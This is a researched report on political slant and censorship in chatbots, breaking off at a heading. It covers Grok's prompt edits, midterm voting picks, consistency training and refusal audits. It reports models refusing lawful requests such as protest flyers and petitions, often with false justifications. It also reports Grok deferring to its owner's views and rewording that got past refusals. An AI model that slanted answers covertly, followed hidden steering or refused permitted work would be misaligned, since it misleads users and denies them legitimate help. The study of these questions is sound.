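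The July episode began when Grok wrote that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence, a claim that NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes as true. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer from around this time in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

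By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and attacking a user over a Jewish surname. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness and stopped Grok's written replies that afternoon. A few days later, xAI blamed different instructions in a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, a code update at 11 p.m. on 7 July had revived old instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. These stayed live for 16 hours, and as a result Grok answered hateful threads with more hatred. xAI says it identified these instructions by experiment. But the removed line and the revived ones pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

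Grok 4, a new version released that week, searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison discovered this behavior, and Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes it. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's instead. If this explanation is right, Grok followed its owner's views without being instructed to. Willison (2025) notes that the company then added an instruction to base answers on "independent analysis", not on the beliefs of Musk or xAI.

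Other changes look more deliberate. When Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would fix it by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The New York Times measured the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey under the successive system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July prompt it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". According to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, more than half of all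 answers had moved right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses, without the editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant but gave Musk only rough control over it.

### Grok and GPT as voting advisers in 2026

Later evidence concerns OpenAI as well as xAI. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. It used the companies' programming interfaces, allowed web search and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Those figures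 leave out refusals and other candidates. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts behind them, with three answers per race:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Another candidate | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |

The local electorate had little effect on which candidate the models chose. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

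The two models also used different sources. Grok's sources included X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. When Convovo switched search off and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In a repeat with 30 races, GPT named 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok named three Democrats and otherwise refused, according to *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026).

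Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to depend on what it searches for and finds, while GPT's preference for Democrats probably comes more from the model itself. However, Convovo changed the question along with the search setting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of search. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) that Convovo could not read and that may contain hidden instructions.

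OpenAI replied that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and both consumer apps refused the same question. But another company could build a voter guide on either interface and unknowingly pass the lean on to its users. The apps also don't always refuse. The Algorithms+Elections Project found two outright endorsements in real ChatGPT accounts, both with memory switched on. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on.

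### Opinion surveys and paired prompts

The older way to measure slant is to give the model an opinion poll and compare its answers with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found substantial gaps between the views of models and those of the US population, and larger gaps for some groups, such as older and widowed people.

Newer surveys use questions closer to what people ask chatbots. For The Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen such questions and recorded which side's arguments they gave. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer. Gemini gave both sides' arguments more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides' arguments in 57% of cases and only the left's in 43%. Grok 4.3 gave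 more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were exclusively left-leaning.

Survey results can be unreliable because rewording a question may change a model's answer. They are also weak evidence of how a chatbot handles other tasks, such as drafting a speech. In a paired-prompt test, researchers send the same request twice and change only the political side. They might ask for a speech in favour of gun control and then one in favour of gun rights, and compare their length, tone and number of caveats.

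The two methods can disagree because having a political lean is different from treating people unequally. A model might choose the left-wing answer to every survey question and still write equally good speeches for both parties. Another might decline to answer the survey but attach warnings to only one party's speech. The Post found Gemini and ChatGPT far apart, yet on a paired test of rhetorical balance Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. The two tests may have used different versions of the models, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the discrepancy.

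### "Covert political bias" and consistency training

That paired test comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses "covert political bias" to mean unequal treatment that is hard to notice in any single answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity. When asked for the same critique of Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

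The test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asks for positive and negative treatments of each. Another model then judges the answers on two measures. For *sentiment consistency*, it compares the two answers in a pair and looks for 38 techniques in seven categories, including selective facts and a higher standard of proof for one side. For *helpfulness consistency*, it grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. A model that hedges on everything does well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that argues wholeheartedly for whatever position the user requests does the reverse.

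| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The name of the second measure is a little misleading, because the score is an average of all the grades and does not measure the gap between the two sides. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would score 50, and so would one that half-helps both. The first measure, a percentage, captures inequality within a pair but does not show which side benefits.

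Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to do better on both. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. About 500 prompts rewarded direct help. For another 500 or so, the researchers first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge placed the model's own answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 earned the most, and the reward was:

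reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two parts multiply, a perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question earns little or nothing.

The trained model beat every commercial model in the table, partly because only its training used the same list of techniques as the test. Qwen also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a more independent check because it uses different prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on that test and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. A system prompt seems to be a poor substitute for training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models became more balanced but less helpful, by about the same amount.

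The method depends heavily on the two reference answers. If the left-leaning one is milder than the right-leaning one, the midpoint shifts, and the model learns to produce slanted answers as if they were balanced. A developer could also create a slant deliberately by giving the highest reward to a score of 4 instead of 3. The training used only about 1,000 prompts and no human labels, so this could inexpensively produce a model with a mild, steady tilt. The published test covers only US and Western topics, and it uses single questions, so it could miss a slant that appears over a long conversation.

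### What slanted answers do to users

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or neither. Participants used it to form opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), and to divide a city's money among services such as education and public safety. In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

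In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had almost no effect. Differences in design and participants may explain why Fisher's results seem to contradict this. The chatbot in the Velez experiment rarely had a chance to discuss the subject, while Fisher's participants had to ask about it, and most of them had no firm opinion to begin with.

A model can have a political slant without anyone adding instructions. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 voters talk briefly with models that already leaned towards Joe Biden over Donald Trump when their developers released them. According to Phan and colleagues, about 20% of the Trump supporters reported less support for him afterwards. That figure includes anyone whose support weakened, so the number who changed their vote may be much smaller.

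A writing assistant can influence people even without a conversation. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from GPT-3, set up to favour one answer. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The effort saved by accepting a suggestion might explain the change in the text, but it less easily explains the survey answers.

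Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to more contested subjects, including the death penalty, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias. Warning people before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect, which is a problem for any policy that relies on labels. The information in the suggestions could not fully explain the effect. One possible explanation is that people come to believe what they have partly written themselves.

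### Moral advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether the chatbot's advice affects people's moral judgements. They used the trolley problem, in which a person can save five lives by sacrificing one. ChatGPT, released only weeks earlier, sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked for their own judgement. The participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, though many of them must have been wrong.

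*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the New York Times column The Ethicist. Good ratings do not prove good judgement. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025) found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most models were also inclined to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. Trolley problems are remote from daily life, and nobody has yet shown how years of advice about parents, colleagues or money affect a person's morals.

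### Whose values, and when teaching them is propaganda

Models have some values that nobody chose. Phan and colleagues used forced choices between outcomes to estimate how Qwen3-14B valued the lives of different groups. Before consistency training, it valued the lives of every non-white group substantially less than those of white people, and the training brought the values much closer to equal. Probably nobody at Qwen's developer wanted such a ranking. A developer who leaves a model's values alone therefore accepts whatever the training text and earlier post-training produced.

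Developers choose other values deliberately. They decide whether an assistant should discourage revenge, how freely it talks about sex, and whether it treats eating meat as a moral question. These choices are also systematic, so whether they amount to propaganda depends largely on whose interests they serve. A company gains little beyond a better reputation from an assistant that advises parents not to hit their children, but it would gain a great deal from one that taught users to distrust AI regulation, and that would be propaganda. By this standard, the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk's name was also propaganda, whoever wrote it.

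The harder cases are questions such as abortion and assisted dying, where a developer may sincerely believe it is right. Churches and schools also promote contested values, but people generally know which church or school they are dealing with and can compare it with others. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about a dying parent does not expect it to promote a position on assisted dying. It seems fair to call moral steering propaganda when a developer systematically promotes one side of an ongoing dispute to advance its own cause and presents the result as impartial advice. It is closer to ordinary persuasion if the assistant openly states its developer's position and gives the best case against it on request. Refusing to advise would avoid the charge of propaganda but leave the person without help.

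### The dispute over neutrality

American conservatives complain that chatbots favour the left. According to Fox News, the conservative Media Research Center argues that they rely on left-wing media. President Trump has signed an order saying that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The left complains that owners and officials can push models to the right. Techdirt calls X Musk's "personal propaganda platform", and Democrats fear that companies will tilt their models to satisfy the order. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington.

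Both complaints have good evidence behind them because they concern different things. The Post's results show that most models give more left-leaning than right-leaning arguments. But the publicly documented cases of an owner criticising particular answers, and of instructions changing soon afterwards, mostly involve Grok. The general lean is therefore closer to bias and the edits to Grok are closer to manipulation, although users receive slanted answers either way.

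Companies say they aim for neutrality but mean different things by it. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic seeks "even-handedness", OpenAI seeks "objectivity" and Meta wants its models to articulate both sides, while Google at first restricted Gemini's election answers. They argue that no objective solution exists. A model that gives both sides equal space will mislead people when the evidence favours one of them. On political violence, for example, an answer halfway between those of Grok's June and July versions would have been balanced but wrong. Metaxa and Engler also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so correcting the lean could make them less accurate. The midpoint also differs between countries, and a compromise between the two American parties on health care would be well to the right in much of Europe.

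Fisher, Appel and colleagues accept much of this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), but argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. This seems right. Nobody can write a perfectly neutral newspaper, but readers can still tell a careful one from a party newsletter. Researchers can check the answer to the violence question, and the accurate answer is the fair one. A request for a campaign speech has no correct answer, but a developer can make sure that both parties get equally good speeches. The argument that neutrality is impossible is strongest on questions of value, where someone has to choose the standard. Phan and colleagues suggest aiming for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before it decides, instead of the midpoint between left and right. The standard would then at least come from someone other than the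 company, although a model used around the world would need more than one assembly.

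## Political censorship in chatbot answers

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counts any refusal on a political topic as hard censorship, whether or not somebody intended it. When the researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, it replied that it could not answer. The Russian model YandexGPT, asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. Neither reply told users anything about the subject, whereas an owner who slants a chatbot, as happened with Grok, changes what it tells them. An audit can measure refusals but can rarely show who wanted them.

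### Where the answer disappears

A chatbot's refusal can come from filtered training text, post-training or an output filter. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares these layers by cost and depth. Filtering the training text costs the most and goes deepest, because a model can't reproduce information it wasn't trained on. Output filters are cheap, but they leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

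| Layer | What a user sees | What happens in a copy run outside the official app |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training text | A vague or mistaken answer, or "I don't know" | The gap remains |
| Trained refusal | A refusal in varying words, which rewording may overcome | The refusal remains until somebody retrains the model |
| Output filter | An error, a stock message, or an answer that vanishes | The model answers |

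Financial Times journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, which a refusal then replaced on the screen. Something other than the model had evidently removed the answer after the model wrote it.

The wording of a refusal can also suggest whether it comes from a filter or from the model's training. Errors and "canned" messages, which repeat word for word in reply to different questions, suggest a filter, while refusals that the model composes itself suggest training. Noels and colleagues, who separate these three types, found that only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT sent canned messages, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did.

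Running an open-weight model outside its official app is a better test of whether its training causes refusals. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) included two DeepSeek models hosted on Google's cloud, with optional filters switched off. They refused about a third of requests for material criticising governments that punish such criticism. DeepSeek's own app cannot have caused those refusals, so training probably did.

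Rewording a refused request can help show whether a model lacks the material or has learned to withhold it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program to rephrase political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts at each. The program got compliant answers to 74.5% of them. These preliminary results suggest that the models were able to help with most of the requests but had declined to.

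### China's rules and the tests behind them

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They also ban obscenity, discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, so developers must meet political and ordinary safety requirements under the same rules.

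A national standard turns the duty into something a company can test. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and has requirements for each stage of development:

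- Developers must sample every source of training text before and after collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also filter whatever they keep.
- During training, safety must be one of the main measures of quality. A developer can meet this requirement with a bank of risky test questions, repeating the test after each update.
- At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks.
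- The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others.

The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's output before any further processing. A company therefore has to build the restrictions into the model instead of relying on a filter in its app, and anyone abroad who downloads an open-weight copy gets them too. Under the last requirement, a chatbot also fails if it refuses too readily, so evasive answers may be the easiest way to meet both requirements.

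According to reporting that Ball and Hackemann cite, the Cyberspace Administration of China expects companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline to answer. About half of the second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the other requirements. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that its stricter demands can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast.

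### Political figures in six languages

Noels and colleagues prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. They did this for 2,371 figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, using only the languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, roughly 5,200 (3.3%) were refusals.

GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions very often in Russian, especially about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. This looks like moderation designed for a domestic audience, but there are exceptions, such as Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model that rarely refused questions about Chinese figures. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused more than the other Western models, especially about people from the United States and other rich countries. No law required that, so commercial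 caution is a more likely reason.

Some of these refusals may be harmless. Noels and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it states that the model has no information about the person, which may be true for an obscure diplomat. The models also date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about today's versions.

### The same request about different countries

A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is strict about everything. Liu and colleagues therefore compared 58 political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. They put both sets to four Chinese and four American models and calculated a difference-in-differences, which is the gap between the two groups on one set minus the gap on the other. With invented refusal rates, it works like this:

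| | Political requests | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 75% | 85% |
| American models | 45% | 75% |
| Gap | 30 points | 10 points |

The Chinese models in this example are stricter on both sets. The 10-point gap on ordinary harmful requests reflects their general strictness, so 30 − 10 = 20 points are specific to politics. The real figure was 18.4 points.

To see whether chance could explain it, Liu and colleagues asked what would happen if a model's origin made no difference. The label "Chinese" would then be arbitrary, and any four of the eight models could carry it. The number of ways to choose four models from eight is:

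(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

The researchers recalculated the result for all 70 assignments. In 17 of them, including the real one, the difference was at least as large as the real difference, which gives a p-value of 0.243. Because the real assignment is always counted, the p-value can never be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014, however many prompts are used. Only more models would lower that limit, and five in each group would allow 252 assignments. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

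This comparison is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. It is also an odd measure of censorship, because most people would want a model to refuse to help rig an election.

The second experiment is much more informative. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests from the point of view of an ordinary citizen who wants help with something lawful and peaceful, such as a petition. Each request came in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, which made 216 prompts in all. The table gives the share that the models refused in English:

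| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it refused and referred the user to official channels. The experiment compares each model with itself, so general strictness cannot explain the Chinese models' 62-point gap. Chinese regulation is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment does not test it. The American models, which are not subject to the same rules, had a gap of 23 points, so 39 points are specific to the Chinese group.

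The pattern also resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could help people to organise. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activities supported the government, the rates were 53.7% and 23.6%. For non-political activities, the gap between the two kinds of request was only 8 percentage points.

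However, the models are less selective than the human censors. They refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anybody. When asked to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly labelled it as harmless in this sense 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that governments learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from the criticism they tolerate, and lose that information when models refuse to write it. A developer has less reason to care about this loss, and would probably rather have its model refuse too much than be held responsible for one forbidden reply.

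### Protest flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds, looked for the same effect across more countries. In March 2026 it sent ten models, including one of Meta's, seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board repeated each request five times, in English and from an Australian address, and obtained 13,524 usable responses.

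The difference appeared in requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, which the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
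| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The explanations for the refusals were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's President Erdogan on the grounds that it could not target world leaders, "regardless of country", but made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply to someone in Australia. A person in Brisbane may therefore get less help protesting about events in Saudi Arabia than about events in London, although the two protests are equally legal in Brisbane.

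The Board says it cannot determine the cause. The models may have learned from their training text to associate these countries with danger, or developers may have trained them to be careful about protests. Developers can apparently avoid the problem, since two of the models never refused and GPT-5.2 treated both groups alike.

Local law does not easily explain the results for Taiwan. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's dispute with China may be enough to make the model treat it as sensitive. The Board's table on Taiwan seems to list several other models in the wrong order, since its figures match the main text only if their names are swapped, but the figures for the two Claude models are not affected.

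Speech laws made no significant difference to how often the models refused the other kinds of request. The models refused to give an opinion on a leader or government 41% of the time for both groups, and refused nearly all requests to justify or joke about violence.

### Omission, evasion and favouritism

A chatbot can withhold help without refusing to answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers neither refused nor helped, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels or buried the help under qualifications. An audit that counts only refusals, or tests only in English, would miss most of this behavior.

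Omissions are harder to measure, because researchers must first decide what a complete answer contains. Noels and colleagues expected a description of a politician to include a detail, such as a link to war crimes, if at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned it. They counted its absence from the other descriptions as soft censorship. At least one crime met this threshold for 310 politicians from one group of rich countries, and GPT-4o left out such a crime in 9% of these cases, or about 28. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude omitted the most, but they also wrote shorter answers, which leave less room for detail.

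This method can miss censorship that all the Chinese models share. With 14 models, an 80% consensus needs 12 of them, so no more than two can leave a fact out. If all three Chinese models omitted the same accusation against a Chinese official, only 11 models could mention it, and the method would record no censorship because there would be no consensus. Noels and colleagues also warn that a mostly Western panel may count a different view of what is relevant as an omission. They found a consensus on crimes for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures, so their results on China rest on few cases.

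A model can also favour its home country while answering every question. *Do language models favor their home countries?* had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several areas of policy. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. However, it rated France's President Macron above Xi, and gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of any country. Mistral, which is French, did not favour Macron more than the other models did. DeepSeek's training text, much of it in English, may have shifted its ratings towards Western opinion. GPT and DeepSeek were also more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly.

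The Oversight Board found a stronger preference for the Chinese authorities' position when it demanded yes-or-no opinions. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China supported the authorities, as did 84% of R1's 56 answers. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey supported the Turkish authorities, so R1 does not favor governments in general.

American models can also pick up a government's view. *AI chatbots may be the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have shaped, but found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

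### Telling a safety refusal from censorship

Claude Opus 4.1 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government on the grounds that such material could put people at risk. This is true for somebody in Beijing, and a model usually has no information about where its user is, so the concern is not merely a pretext. A warning would still address the danger and leave the decision to the user. Refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish concern for safety from political suppression.

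Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate the two by removing whatever might make a request harmful. Their dataset, PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts), has 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half adapt questions that are sensitive in China to other countries. The researchers then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. If a model refuses even that, they reason, it is avoiding the subject and not a harmful act, so they call the refusal censorship. They also calculated how much of the original refusal rate disappeared:

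share that disappears = 1 − (refusal rate for topics ÷ refusal rate for full prompts)

| Model | Full prompts | Topics only | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 (the version built on Llama 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

The first and last rows are worth comparing because DeepSeek made its version by training a Llama model of the same size on answers from its own R1. DeepSeek's version refused fewer of the full prompts than Llama did but about twelve times as many of the bare topics, so it may well have learned to avoid those subjects from R1's answers. Yadav and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but 87% of its responses to the bare topics were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the remaining 13% are a poor basis for judging the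 model.

The test can mistake sensible caution about a bare topic, such as making weapons, for censorship. It can also miss censorship if a model agrees to discuss the Tiananmen massacre but then refuses the first real question about it. Liu's method of changing only the country avoids both problems, because the act and its dangers stay much the same. The method can't rule out that a petition is riskier for its organisers in Shanghai than in Atlanta, but that would not explain why changing the country affects Chinese models so much more than American ones.

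### Are alignment researchers helping the censors?

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods work equally well for any intention. The training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can teach it to refuse questions about a massacre, and only the examples have to change. Research that makes refusals harder to evade therefore does the same for censorship. Ball and Hackemann call such control misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see it nor object. Their examples include China's refusal questions and the instructions given to Grok.

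They do not want the research to stop, since models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users. They propose independent audits, competition between models, and that researchers be more open about how others could use their work. Some libertarians would go further and welcome jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as a fallback for people living under censorship.

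A good reply is that censors hardly need alignment research. China already keeps Western chatbots out, and apps were blocking forbidden words before any alignment method existed. On this view, giving up the research would deprive the public of its protection while barely hindering censors. But bans and word lists are crude, and people notice them. Alignment allows a government to have a capable assistant that people want to use and that steers them away from certain subjects without their noticing.

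Current methods do not yet censor chatbots very well. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused more than the theory of censorship would predict, and rewording got past their refusals in three cases out of four. Alignment researchers are working on both problems, over-refusal and jailbreaks, for good reasons unrelated to censorship. If they succeed, censors will benefit too, which makes it more important for outsiders to be able to check what a model has learned to refuse.

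## Using language models to find and silence critics

A government can use a language model to monitor what people write to each other. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) predicted this use. A language model needs only a few examples to become an accurate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), and such classifiers could find political dissent in amounts of text that had previously required millions of human analysts.

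### What a model adds to a keyword filter

In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and "immortality". The colleague never received the message, and another user found that the app blocked the phrase for him too. A keyword filter, which compares each message with a list of forbidden words, could do this. But it would also block a fantasy fan's message about immortality, and it would miss a joke about ordering the cake for somebody's 150th birthday.

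A language model can read a whole message and judge who a joke is about. It can also rank posts so that officials see the most sensitive first, and condense several years of someone's posts into a paragraph on their political views. An official can make the model look for posts about a new scandal by adding a sentence to its instructions, whereas an older classifier would need a new set of labelled examples.

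Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, sees a weakness in AI censorship that scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the less open dissent there is to train its software on, and people switch to puns and code words. Training on foreign posts only partly helps, because critics on X write differently from critics on Weibo. Language models probably reduce this problem, since they are trained on a lot of uncensored text and can follow a written rule without many examples, but they still have trouble with new puns.

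Chinese companies therefore still employ people to review content. For *The party's AI* (2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. AI does the first pass, and the reviewers handle satire, coded speech and newly sensitive topics. Employers asked for "political acumen" but most often paid only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Many reviewers also report the software's mistakes and new slang to its engineers, which helps train the system that may replace them. Some companies look for speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan, languages that commercial Chinese models handle badly. The Chinese state is funding models for these languages, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in them.

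### The dataset on an open server

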